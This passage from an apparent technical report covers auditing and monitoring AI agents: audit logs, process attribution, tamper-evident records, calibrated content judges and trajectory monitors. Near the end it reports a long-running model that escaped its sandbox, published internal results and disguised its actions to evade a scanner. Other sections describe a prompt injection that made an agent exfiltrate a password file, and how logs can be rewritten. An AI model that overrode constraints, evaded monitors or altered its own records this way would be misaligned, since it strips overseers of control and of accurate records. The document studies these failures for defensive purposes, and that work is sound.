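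If the record omits the tool's version, a reviewer can't tell what the approved call was able to do. If it omits the authority, it shows that the payment was under the cap but not that anyone had let the assistant pay suppliers. The gate should also record refusals. If it logged only what it allowed, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the gate had refused the $2,500 invoice or the assistant had never proposed it.

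Clocks on two machines rarely agree exactly, so the record should include which clock each time came from. Suppose the user withdraws access at 2:02 by the gate's clock and the mail server logs an email at 2:03, but the server's clock runs two minutes fast. The email left at 2:01, before the withdrawal, so the assistant kept rule C.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

The company can use an existing format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records programs produce about their own work. The format's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that includes its own identifier and its parent's. The spans of a run form a tree, called a trace, with the agent at the top and its calls to models and tools below.

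OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the span for running an agent, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the one for executing a tool. In their April 2026 versions, they compare with the record above as follows:

| Needed in the record | OpenTelemetry field | When software should fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Agent's ID, name and version; conversation ID | When available |
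| Tool and call | Tool name, call ID | By default, the ID if available |
| Exact arguments | Tool call arguments | Only if the user opts in |
| Result | Tool call result, or an error type after a failure | Result only if the user opts in |
| Time, parent and children | Start, end and identifiers of each span | Always |
| Tool version, authority, verdict | None | – |

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out the content of tool calls because it is often sensitive and large, so the trace would show that the assistant called the payment tool but not whom it paid or how much. If the connection to the bank fails, the span may record only the error type "timeout", whether or not the money moved.

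The gaps in the last row are understandable because the usual readers of these traces are developers. As TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out, a developer tracing a failure needs to know which build of the agent ran. An auditor needs to know who authorised the agent, under what constraints, and whether the constraints held. The broader attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has a field for labels such as "pass" and "fail", but that field is for grading a model's response, for example on relevance. The company can add its own fields for the verdict and the authority, although other firms' software won't recognise them.

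The conventions are also still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41 and notes that the conventions still had development status in May 2026. OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository, where they may have gained fields. Release 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, but OpenTelemetry tells older software to keep its old format unless the user chooses the new one. Two programs at the same company could therefore record the same fact under different field names, so each record should include the version it follows.

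In ordinary telemetry, operators often keep only a sample of traces to save money. This works well for finding slow requests, but a company that logged payments this way and kept one trace in ten would lose the evidence for nine payments in ten.

### Reports and observations

A span is a report from software that took part in the run, and it can be wrong or incomplete. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) separates such reports from the operating system's independent observations. A logged shell command doesn't prove that the process ran. Conversely, the operating system may observe a process contacting a server, but the process number doesn't identify the agent or tool call behind it.

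When the assistant runs the script that merges the payroll sheet into march_summary.pdf, the harness records that the assistant ran a summary script and that it succeeded. The operating system logs a Python process opening the payroll sheet and writing a PDF. To trace the leak to the summary call, a reviewer has to match the two records, which is difficult if several agents were running Python at the time.

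AgentSight, a system from Zheng and colleagues, copies an agent's model traffic before encryption and uses three signals to connect it to system events. It follows process lineage (the chain from each process to the one that started it), looks for system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and searches those events for file names, addresses or commands that also appear in the response. A second language model then checks the combined trace for suspicious behavior.

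In one test, a hidden prompt on a web page led a coding agent to send a password file to an outside server. Zheng and colleagues recorded 521 events, which the software merged into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score. Tracing made three developer tasks take 0.4% to 4.9% longer, with three runs of each. Zheng and colleagues claim that the three signals together definitively establish what caused what, but they report no error rate for the matching. Closeness in time is weak evidence of cause when two agents work at once, since both may start a process within the same half-second.

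### How ExecWeave matches commands to processes

ExecWeave is more cautious. It keeps the original reports and observations in separate files and draws a link between them only when one candidate remains. For a reported command $s$, let $K(s)$ be the set of observed processes that fit it. Then

$$\phi(s) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } K(s) = \{r\},\\ \bot & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ means that the software makes no match. The search covers at most three seconds by default and stops earlier if the command finishes or the agent issues another one. A process fits if its program name or its arguments match. ExecWeave marks every link it makes this way as inferred and not causal, and gives it the second-lowest of five evidence grades. Only unclassified or missing support ranks lower. A conclusion that relies on several links gets the grade of the weakest.

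Wong and Chen would rather their software give no answer than guess, because a wrong link can lead to one agent being blamed for another's action. In their tests on artificial event streams, the software gave no answer when it found several candidates, whereas a variant that always chose the nearest process made false links.

The rule fails when the true process is missing from the record. Suppose the summary script finishes too quickly for the collector to see it, and meanwhile an earlier script starts a Python process to check the payroll. The record contains only one Python process, so $K(s)$ has one member and ExecWeave links the summary call to the payroll check. The reviewer would conclude that the summary script had opened the payroll sheet. Wong and Chen produced this kind of error deliberately by removing the true process and leaving one other process that matched. They also found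 that a simpler rule, which matches only on the program's path, did as well as theirs on these streams, so the tests are no evidence that the extra heuristics improve accuracy.

It is better for the harness to run each script in its own container than to guess. Everything the script starts then belongs to that container, and the harness can record which call created the container. Similarly, the approval number in the bank's ledger identifies the call without any matching by time.

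### What a sampling collector misses

ExecWeave's portable collector misses some processes because it takes snapshots of the running processes at fixed intervals, and a process that starts and ends between two snapshots leaves no entry. Wong and Chen measured how often this happens by starting short-lived processes at random moments, 30 times for each combination of lifetime and interval. Some of their results are below. The last column gives a simple prediction that instantaneous snapshots taken $T$ apart will record a process of lifetime $d$ with probability $\min(1, d/T)$.

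| Median lifetime | Interval | Processes seen | Share seen | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 | 60% | 82% |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 of 30 | 57% | 72% |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 | 70% | 61% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 | 43% | 53% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 | 0% | 3% |

The prediction matches the general pattern but is too high at the shortest interval, where the 95% confidence interval for the share seen is 42% to 75%. Scheduling delays probably explain part of the gap, because they can make the real interval longer than the setting. The collector saw no processes in the last row, but detection was still possible. At a 3% chance per process, we would expect it to see about one in 30.

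Watching this closely was also expensive. Wong and Chen ran identical work with and without the collector:

| Workload | Median time without | Median time with | Median added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| Medium | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| Long | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

The short workload has the highest percentage overhead partly because the times include starting and stopping the collector. The long workload also has substantial overhead, which start-up alone is unlikely to explain. All three workloads consist largely of file operations and new processes, so the percentage should be smaller for an assistant that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

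ExecWeave also has a Linux collector based on strace, a tool that records a program's requests to the operating system as they happen. The collector can attribute file and network activity to particular processes, but Wong and Chen did not include it in their controlled comparison.

### Recording events as they happen

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collector that records events as they happen instead of taking snapshots. The collector uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever a chosen event occurs. Starting a process triggers a record even if the process lasts only a millisecond.

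Agent-Warden marks the agent's process and then spreads the mark by four rules:

- A process passes its mark to any process it starts.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- A marked process that ends marks its parent.

These rules can follow an effect beyond the agent's own processes. Suppose the assistant's script saves a report in a shared folder, and at midnight an unrelated job reads the folder and prepares an email to the auditor. The assistant's trace ends when its script finishes, but Agent-Warden would mark the midnight job when that job reads the report.

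Cui and colleagues tested a similar chain. An agent's script wrote a file, another command renamed it, and an independent program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a platform that records what instrumented applications report, could not trace the chain past the file. Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of its two versions on each of two machines. The result is repeatable, but every run used the same prepared workload, so it is not a detection rate. We also can't compare it directly with ExecWeave's 18 of 30.

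The added time was 0.2% to 3.5% on a test that created processes and handled files 1,000 times. These figures are far below ExecWeave's for broadly similar work, though the programs and machines differed. The lowest figure, 0.2%, had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so the true overhead on that machine could be slightly higher or too small to measure.

Agent-Warden doesn't record network connections, files that a program maps directly into memory, or operations through io_uring, a faster Linux interface for reading and writing. A script could therefore contact the bank without Agent-Warden recording it, so the company would still need its monitor at the network exit. Marks on files can disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. The fourth rule also marks a parent that never used its child's output, so a mark indicates possible influence but doesn't prove that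 data flowed.

### Inferring from silence

A reviewer often wants to show that something did not happen, for example that no script contacted the bank. An empty log is evidence of this only to the extent that the collector would have recorded the contact if it had happened.

Suppose a script starts five short processes and the collector sees each with probability 0.6, independently. The chance that it records all five is

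$$0.6^5 \approx 0.078,$$

or about 8%. In more than nine cases out of ten, the log would be missing at least one. The 0.6 is itself an estimate from 30 trials, and the ends of its confidence interval give anything from about 1% to 24%.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a script may start all five processes together, so that one snapshot catches all of them or none. In that extreme case, the chance of a complete record rises to 60%, but the chance of missing everything also rises, from about 1% to 40%. A reviewer who finds no sign of the script's processes would then have only weak evidence that the script did not run.

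The value of silence can be put in figures. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that a script started a process to contact the bank, and that the collector would record such a process with probability $p$. If the log shows nothing, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-p)}{0.1\,(1-p) + 0.9}.$$

It falls from 10% to about 4% with $p = 0.6$, and to 0.1% with $p = 0.99$. At the 3% detection rate predicted for the 500-millisecond snapshots, it stays close to 10%.

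A missing record in the gate's own log can be much stronger evidence. If the gate always stores a record before it releases a payment, a missing record means that it released nothing, provided that nobody has deleted the record. This requires the gate to stop payments whenever it can't reach the log. The company still has to compare the log with the bank's ledger to find payments made by other routes. Collectors that only watch can't offer the same assurance, but they can number their records and count any events they drop when they fall behind, which makes some gaps visible.

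### Records that nobody can quietly change

An assistant that can write to its own log can remove the evidence of what it did, and so can an attacker who controls one of its scripts. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Let $r_i$ be the $i$th record and $H$ a cryptographic hash function. The log stores with each record the fingerprint

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $\|$ joins the previous fingerprint to the new record. Changing the $3,000 in record 4812 to $300 changes $h_{4812}$ and therefore every fingerprint after it.

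The chain alone doesn't protect the log from someone who can rewrite all of it. They can change record 4812 and recompute all the later fingerprints, or delete the most recent records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Wong and Chen acknowledge this weakness in ExecWeave, which stores a list of fingerprints to reveal changes. The list does not protect against an attacker if it is stored in the same writable place as the evidence.

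The company therefore needs to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere the attacker can't reach. It could send $h_i$ to an outside service every hour, which would expose any later change to records made before each copy. Records made since the last copy would remain at risk, so frequent copies matter most for payments. The records should go to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, using credentials that the assistant and its scripts don't have. An administrator may still be able to erase the disk, and the outside copy of the fingerprint would help expose that too.

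These measures do not correct a false record. If the payment tool returns "paid" when it paid nobody, the chain preserves that false result unchanged.

### What happens on other people's machines

Local records cover only the company's own machines. If a payments firm runs the tool on its own server, the company can record the call, the connection and the reply. Wong and Chen note that this evidence can't show what the server did internally unless its owner provides further records.

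The company can ask the firm to store the call's identifier and return it with the firm's own logs. This helps connect the two sets of records, but the firm's logs are still only reports. The company can use the bank's ledger instead for payments, but there may be no equivalent for a remote tool that searches documents or processes images. In that case, the company has to accept that part of the run is unobserved.

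### Privacy and the cost of keeping records

A complete log can itself cause the leak that rule B was meant to prevent. If the company stores every argument and result, the log will contain invoices, staff emails and the payroll sheet, possibly in a system that many engineers can search. Wong and Chen warn that full records can also include passwords and source code.

For production use with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the span. The company can then let engineers see that the assistant sent an attachment at 2:03 without letting them open it. It can also keep a hash of the attachment after deleting the file. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that the file sent was the one the gate approved, but can't use it to check again whether the file contained personal data. Salaries and account numbers need more protection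 than a plain hash, because someone can hash every likely value until one matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this.

Separate storage also lets the company delete an attachment without invalidating any later fingerprint in the hash chain, provided the chained record contains only the attachment's keyed hash.

The kinds of record need very different amounts of storage. At 2 kilobytes each, a thousand gate records a day would take up about 0.7 gigabytes a year. ExecWeave's long workload produced 12.43 mebibytes in less than seven seconds, or about 6.5 gibibytes an hour if it ran continuously. It seems sensible to keep the gate's decisions for years, subject to whatever the law requires, and the machine's detailed events for weeks. The company would lose some ability to investigate a leak discovered late, so it should keep the detailed events longer for runs that opened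 the payroll sheet or that the gate refused.

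## Setting error limits for monitors that judge content

Rule B, unlike rules A and C, depends on a judge that will sometimes be wrong. The company can limit how often forbidden emails get through, but a lower limit means stopping more permitted emails, and the company needs labelled examples to support any limit it claims.

### Misses and false blocks

Suppose the judge scores every email for how likely it is to break rule B, and the gate blocks emails at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, the share of forbidden emails that get through. It also raises the false-block rate, the share of permitted emails that the gate stops. Here is an invented judge with only three scores:

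| Score | Share of forbidden emails | Share of permitted emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Medium | 18% | 25% | 0.72 |
| Low | 2% | 70% | 0.03 |

If the gate blocks only high-scoring emails, it misses 20% of forbidden emails and stops 5% of permitted ones. If it also blocks medium-scoring emails, it misses 2% and stops 30%. To miss exactly 5%, it can block every high-scoring email and a random five in six medium-scoring ones, which stops about 26% of permitted emails. Out of 1,000 emails, 20 of them forbidden, this gate would catch 19 and wrongly stop about 253.

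No other use of these scores does better. Catching one more percentage point of the forbidden emails costs 0.06 points of false blocks among the high scores, 1.4 among the medium scores and 35 among the low ones. The cheapest way to catch 95% is therefore to block all the high scores and then as many medium ones as necessary. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933. For any tolerated miss rate, the lowest false-block rate comes from blocking an email with evidence $x$ whenever

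$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{forbidden})}{P(x \mid \text{permitted})} > c,$$

with a random choice at the cut-off $c$ if needed. The curve of lowest false-block rates, one for each miss rate, is the Neyman-Pearson frontier. It is the function $\text{roc}_I(\beta)$ that Ray uses to compare observation points.

A wrapper around the judge might rescale the score, add a second threshold or hold back some emails at random. Any such wrapper assigns each score a probability of blocking the email, and the calculation above covers every possible assignment.

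A second judge can help by adding information that the first judge's score lacks. If each of two judges misses 10% of forbidden emails and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones, a gate that blocks when either judge flags will miss between 0% and 10% of forbidden emails and block between 5% and 10% of permitted ones, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap. But even a large panel of judges can't do better than the best possible test on the text they all read.

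Anthropic's automatic approval mode for Claude Code, which the company describes as a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails, illustrates the trade-off between blocking ordinary actions and missing overeager ones. According to the site gu-log (2026), which relays Anthropic's figures, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. The full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% but missed 17%. These figures are consistent with a second stage that mostly releases actions the first stage blocked. The 17% is based on 52 examples, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

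A judge can also have a poor frontier because its score measures the wrong thing. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a score that estimates how much a tool call depends on the user's request and how much on outside text. They built 24 cases in which the user authorises an action, such as a transfer to Alice, and moved one necessary value, such as her account number, from the user's request to the reply of a legitimate tool. The action was the same and still authorised, but the score shifted towards indicating an attack in all 24 cases. The average shift was larger than when the researchers replaced the action with an unauthorised one.

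When the threshold was set to flag none of the authorised actions, the score missed 75% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 62.5% with another. The accounts assistant takes account numbers from the supplier register, so a gate built on this score might stop many of its ordinary payments.

### How errors add up over a run

A low miss rate per email can still produce a high rate of leaks per run. Let $q$ be the chance that a step proposes a violation, $\beta$ the miss rate and $H$ the number of steps. Each step lets a violation through with probability $q\beta$, so if the steps are independent,

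$$P(\text{at least one violation gets through}) = 1-(1-q\beta)^H.$$

With $q = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $H = 50$, the result is about 4.9%. If the agent proposes a violation at every step, it is about 92%.

The formula assumes that $q$ and $\beta$ stay constant during the run, that violations and misses are independent across steps, and that the gate's decisions don't change what the agent proposes later. Real runs often break the second assumption. If the assistant sends the same payroll summary to ten suppliers, the judge reads almost the same text ten times and will probably catch all ten emails or none. In the extreme case where all 50 emails are forbidden and the judge misses either all of them or none, the chance of a leak is 5% instead of 92%, but a leak would involve all 50 emails.

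Even if the steps are dependent, the chance of at least one leak can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, $Hq\beta$. In the first example this sum is 5%, so dependence could raise the 4.9% chance only slightly. A change in $q$ is much more dangerous, because an assistant that normally drafts one forbidden email in fifty might draft one at every step once hijacked.

False blocks accumulate in the same way. If each one were independent of the others, Anthropic's first stage, with its 8.5% false-block rate, would interrupt about 99% of harmless 50-step runs, and the full pipeline, at 0.4%, would interrupt about 18%. This may be why the company accepts a higher miss rate.

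### Conformal calibration

The company doesn't know $\beta$ and has to estimate it from examples, and a lucky sample can make a judge look better than it is. Conformal calibration chooses the threshold with an allowance for this. The general method comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), and Ray applies it to gates as follows:

1. Collect $n$ forbidden emails and have the judge score them.
2. Choose a limit $\tau$ on the miss rate and compute $k = \lfloor (n+1)\tau \rfloor$, which is $(n+1)\tau$ rounded down.
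3. Set the threshold at the $k$th lowest score. If $k$ is zero, block everything.

With 99 forbidden emails and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The gate will miss the next forbidden email only if that email ranks among the five lowest of all 100. If every rank is equally likely, the chance of a miss is at most 5 in 100. The argument doesn't depend on how the judge works or how its scores are distributed.

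It does need exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new forbidden emails would not change their joint probabilities. A random sample of forbidden emails from the same stream satisfies this, but examples that an employee invents may not. A new model, tool or type of client can also break exchangeability after calibration.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested the effect of a change of tools by calibrating on three of AgentDojo's four task groups and applying the thresholds to the fourth, which used different tools. Calibrating on the pooled data met the 2% limit in only 12 of 24 combinations of model and task group, while calibrating separately for each field met it in all 24. Finer calibration can therefore help, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will after a change of tools. Text written to mislead the judge can also raise the miss rate above the calibrated one,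 and the certificate then fails unless the company has tightened its limit by the largest possible rise.

The limit is also an average over both the calibration data and the new example, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The company draws only one calibration sample, which may be unlucky. If the examples are independent and the threshold is the lowest of 999 scores, there is about a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.1%.

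### How many examples a limit needs

Say the company wants at most 5% of runs to contain a leak, and a run may send 50 emails. Splitting the limit evenly gives each email 0.1%. For $k$ to be at least 1,

$$(n+1) \times 0.001 \ge 1,$$

so the company needs at least 999 forbidden emails. With fewer, the method blocks everything, even if the judge gave every forbidden email a higher score than any permitted one. If 2% of emails are forbidden, someone would have to label about 50,000 to find 999.

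This calculation allows for every email in a run being forbidden. If the company could be sure that the rate of forbidden emails stayed at 2%, a miss rate of 5% per forbidden email and 19 examples would be enough. But a certificate based on that rate would fail if a hijacked assistant started drafting more forbidden emails, which is when the company most needs it.

Ray also describes calibration on whole runs. Each run counts as one example, and its score is the lowest score the judge gave to any of its forbidden emails, since a rising threshold would miss that email first. A run without forbidden emails gets an infinite score. The company then applies the same three steps with the full 5% limit, which takes only 19 runs, or 950 emails to label. However, whole runs must be exchangeable with future runs, and a single forbidden email with a very low score can force the threshold down and cause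 many false blocks.

The company can also reduce the number of examples it needs by using the judge less often. Rule B concerns only addresses off the approved list, and a program can check the list exactly. If a counter in the gate also limits each run to two emails to addresses off the list, the error limit for each email is 2.5% and the company needs only 39 examples.

The table also gives the number of examples needed to be 95% confident in the one threshold the company uses. This number comes from solving $(1-\tau)^n \le 0.05$, assuming independent examples and a threshold at the lowest score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that requirements of this kind are older than language-model monitors.

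| What counts as one example | Limit for each | Needed for the average | Needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden email, up to 50 in a run | 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| A forbidden email, up to 2 in a run | 2.5% | 39 | 119 |
| A whole run | 5% | 19 | 59 |

None of these certificates limits the false-block rate, so the company has to measure that separately.

### Ray's test of 23 judges

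In experiments published in July 2026, Ray had 23 judges score 132 short texts from AgentDojo. The 97 ordinary user requests counted as permitted, and the 35 attackers' goals counted as violations. Ray split the texts in half 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. With a 5% limit, every judge's threshold blocked everything.

This result follows from the sample size alone, a cause Ray acknowledges. Half of 35 is 17 or 18, so $(n+1)\tau$ is at most $19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$, which rounds down to zero. A perfect judge would also have blocked everything, so the result is no evidence about the quality of these 23 judges.

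At a 10% limit, the threshold is the lowest score among the calibration violations, and the results start to depend on the judge. Gemma-2-9B, the open-weight reference model, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of permitted requests. At a 20% limit it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence bound on its miss rate was 26.4%, above the limit. Of the 92 combinations of judge and limit, 24 blocked everything, only 26 had an upper bound within the limit, and the other 42 had a measured miss rate within the limit but an upper bound above it.

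Larger models were not reliably better judges. Ray compared the judges by the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random permitted request, counting ties as half. That chance ranged from 66% to 86%, and no judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, which scored 81%.

The false-block rates may be high partly because the judges read only the bare instructions, without the tool calls or the earlier conversation. Some attackers' goals look harmless unless the reader knows that an outsider wrote them. Showing the judges where each instruction came from might help, though in Ray's test with pairs of identical calls, only the 7-billion-parameter judge made much use of that information.

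Judges did much better on a smaller set of 60 complete tool calls. Calibrated to a 10% limit, the 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6.4% of violations and blocked 3% of permitted calls. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a similar miss rate but blocked 58% of permitted calls, and a half-billion-parameter judge blocked every call. Accuracy also depends on the type of violation. Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier, missed 15% of violations in this set and 46% of those from AgentDojo, with a false-block rate of about 10% on both. The company would need to test a judge on its own emails before trusting a supplier's figures.

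### Gates in live runs

Ray also added gates to live AgentDojo runs, in which a 7-billion-parameter agent carried out tasks while reading injected instructions. Each condition had 949 runs with the same tasks and attacks. The threshold was 0.5 for the 3-billion-parameter judge and 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

| | No gate | 7-billion-parameter judge | 3-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
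| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3-billion-parameter judge cut attacks by more than 90%, but it blocked 78% of calls. Blocking that many at random would also stop many attacks, so the drop is weak evidence that the judge recognised them. The agent completed 70 fewer tasks with this gate, and 57 of those were office tasks. No attack succeeded in the 560 office tasks with or without the gate, yet it blocked 85% of calls there. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the agent completed only slightly fewer tasks, but the reduction in attacks was not statistically significant across the task groups.

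A judge could rank written examples well and still be poor at blocking attacks. Gemma-2-9B had one of the higher scores in the test of 23 judges, but none of the three thresholds that Ray tried with it significantly reduced attacks in the two groups of tasks tested. In banking, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9.

Ray then repeated the 389 runs in the three groups where attacks could succeed, and compared each run with and without the 3-billion-parameter judge. In 34 cases the attack succeeded only without the judge, and in 5 only with it. Ray attributes these five to the agent taking a different path after being blocked. Some may be due to chance, since repeating the runs without the judge gave 38 successful attacks instead of 45.

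### What the agent does after a block

A run usually continues after a block. The agent reads that its call failed and proposes something else, which may be better or worse. If the gate stops the payroll attachment, the assistant might send the auditor a clean summary, give up, or paste the salaries into the body of the email.

Ahad and colleagues tracked what agents did after a block by AttriGuard, a defence that checks whether an agent would still make a tool call if outside text had less control over the model. In runs where outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions of the kind under study, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and in all nine runs the agent failed to achieve the user's intended result. In the version they tested, a block could also make the software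 skip the usual check on the next batch of calls. Across all 210 runs with AttriGuard, 18 of 168 sensitive calls went through unchecked.

The wording of the refusal can matter too. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a rule-based gate on a benchmark of conversational agents. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate, 70.9% when refusals came with feedback, and 68.9% when refusals gave no feedback. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer model that approves or denies its coding agent's actions outside the sandbox. After a denial, the agent is instructed to find a materially safer path or ask the user. In an illustrative snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions, and the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask in three.

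Because the agent reacts to being blocked, records of runs without a gate can't generally predict how a gate will perform. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents, each of which makes at most two proposals. When nothing is blocked, the agents behave identically, and the second proposal is always harmless. After a block, one agent makes a harmless second proposal, while the other sometimes tries a new violation. A gate that must prevent every violation can let the first agent continue but has to block the second agent again, which causes more false blocks. Since the ungated logs are the same for both agents, no analysis of them can determine how many false blocks the company will see.

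The agent's reaction to a block also changes which gate is best. In another of Ray's models, a first proposal scores high 40% of the time, and 80% of high-scoring proposals are violations. After a block, the agent makes a second proposal, which always scores low but is still a violation 60% of the time if the first scored high. A gate that uses only the second proposal's score can't distinguish it from any other low-scoring proposal. When the risk per run is held at 5%, the best gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

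### What logs can predict

Logs are more useful for a gate that ends the run at its first block, because the gated run matches the logged one until that block and the agent does nothing afterwards. *SafeMCP* (2026) uses this distinction in its tests, evaluating stop-only guardrails on recorded runs and using live runs for guardrails that change the agent's later behaviour.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, set out the conditions for using logs to predict a gate's effect. Nothing else about the system may change, and the agent must not know about the gate. When they announced a gate in the agent's prompt, the agent aborted more runs than the logs predicted. The log must also record when harm occurred, because a gate can't prevent harm that occurs before it stops the run. In one test, a log with this detail supported an upper limit of 6.4% on harmful runs, while the best limit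 without it was 15.9%.

They also tested two gates that refuse a call and let the agent try again, using a log of 7,200 ungated runs in a sandbox. These are the estimated and actual shares of runs with harm:

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range consistent with the log | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Estimate if every block ended the run | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Estimate after continuing blocked runs from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
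| Live result | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Zhao and colleagues required an upper confidence bound on harm of at most 25%. The log alone was not enough to determine whether either gate passed. Treating each block as the end of the run would have approved gate 1, which failed in live runs. Continuing the blocked runs from saved copies of the sandbox gave the same decisions as live testing and used about half the agent calls that a live test would need to reach them. The method depends on restoring everything that affects the agent, but the researchers checked only the files. The accounts company could restore its sandbox but not a supplier's inbox, so it would need a simulated mail server for these tests.

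The same problem affects conformal certificates. An assistant that rewrites a blocked email produces text unlike the calibration examples, and its second attempt may be more likely to get past the judge. The company can avoid this by ending the run at the first blocked email. Any email that gets through would then also have got through in the corresponding ungated run, so a limit calibrated on whole ungated runs still holds. However, each false block then ends a whole run instead of stopping one email. With two judged emails per run and a false-block rate of 3%, about 6% of harmless runs would end early.

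## Monitoring long runs and several agents together

Even a gate that ends the run at its first blocked email can miss a violation made up of steps that each look acceptable. For example, the printer's invoices for $3,000 and $2,500 are each acceptable under rule A, but their total is not. A run that lasts for days allows many more such combinations. When several agents work at once, the steps may be spread across different runs, each with its own monitor.

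### What the monitor has to remember

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes a run in which an online shop's assistant looks up an order, checks the returns policy and proposes a $127 refund. The refund call looks fine on its own, but a monitor has recorded from the earlier steps that the customer hasn't sent the item back and that proof of receipt must come before a refund. The monitor blocks the call, and the assistant asks for confirmation of the return instead.

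The accounts company could have a similar rule that the assistant pays for goods only after the warehouse has confirmed delivery. The monitor can enforce this with one flag per invoice, but Barke and Murali want it to also record where each fact came from and when. Otherwise an invoice with the words "goods delivered" on it could set the flag, or a delivery confirmed on Monday could still count on Friday, after the company has sent the goods back.

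A monitor doesn't need to store the whole run to enforce rules like these. It can keep a summary, as long as the summary never merges two histories that the rule treats differently. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, works out the cost of merging them. Let $C(h)$ be the set of actions that the rule permits after a history $h$, and let $\phi(h)$ be the monitor's summary of $h$. A monitor that has only the summary $z$ can safely allow only the actions in

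$$\mathcal{B}(z) = \bigcap_{h:\,\phi(h)=z} C(h),$$

which are the actions permitted after every history with that summary.

If the gate for rule A recorded only whether the printer had received anything today, it couldn't distinguish a history with $3,000 paid from one with $5,000 paid, so it would have to block every further payment to the printer. Recording the total fixes this. The gate doesn't need to record the order of the earlier payments, because the order never affects what the rule permits.

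Heng also describes a way to find a good summary. Software searches for two situations that share a summary but differ in what the rules permit, adds a field that separates them, and repeats until it finds no such pair. In a test on projects whose rules changed partway through, the method kept a sufficient set of fields at 28% of the cost of sharing every field. The search has to run again after each rule change, because a new rule may depend on something nobody was recording.

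### Reviewing the whole trajectory

All of this assumes a written rule, but an agent that works for hours may find routes that no rule covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post of 20 July, describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry.

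This model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one internal test, it spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and then published results meant only for an internal channel. In another case, a scanner blocked an attempt to access restricted material, and the model disguised what it was doing so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that this was to get past the scanner.

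The scanner failed because it checked each piece of the model's work separately, and each piece looked acceptable. The evidence was in the sequence of a blocked attempt followed by a disguised one. OpenAI concluded that a monitor also has to consider the outcome a series of actions is leading to. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, meaning everything the model has done so far, for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can resume it if the alarm was false.

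A monitor of this kind would still have a record of the accounts assistant's blocked payroll attachment when the assistant pasted the salaries into a message a minute later. The monitor should also keep the user's instructions outside the conversation. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the new model to do better.

Rereading the whole trajectory takes a lot of computation. A monitor that does so after each of 1,000 steps reads about 500,000 steps. Reading a summary takes less, but the summary may leave out a detail that matters later. The trajectory monitor is also a judge of meaning, so its misses can accumulate over a run like those of any other judge.

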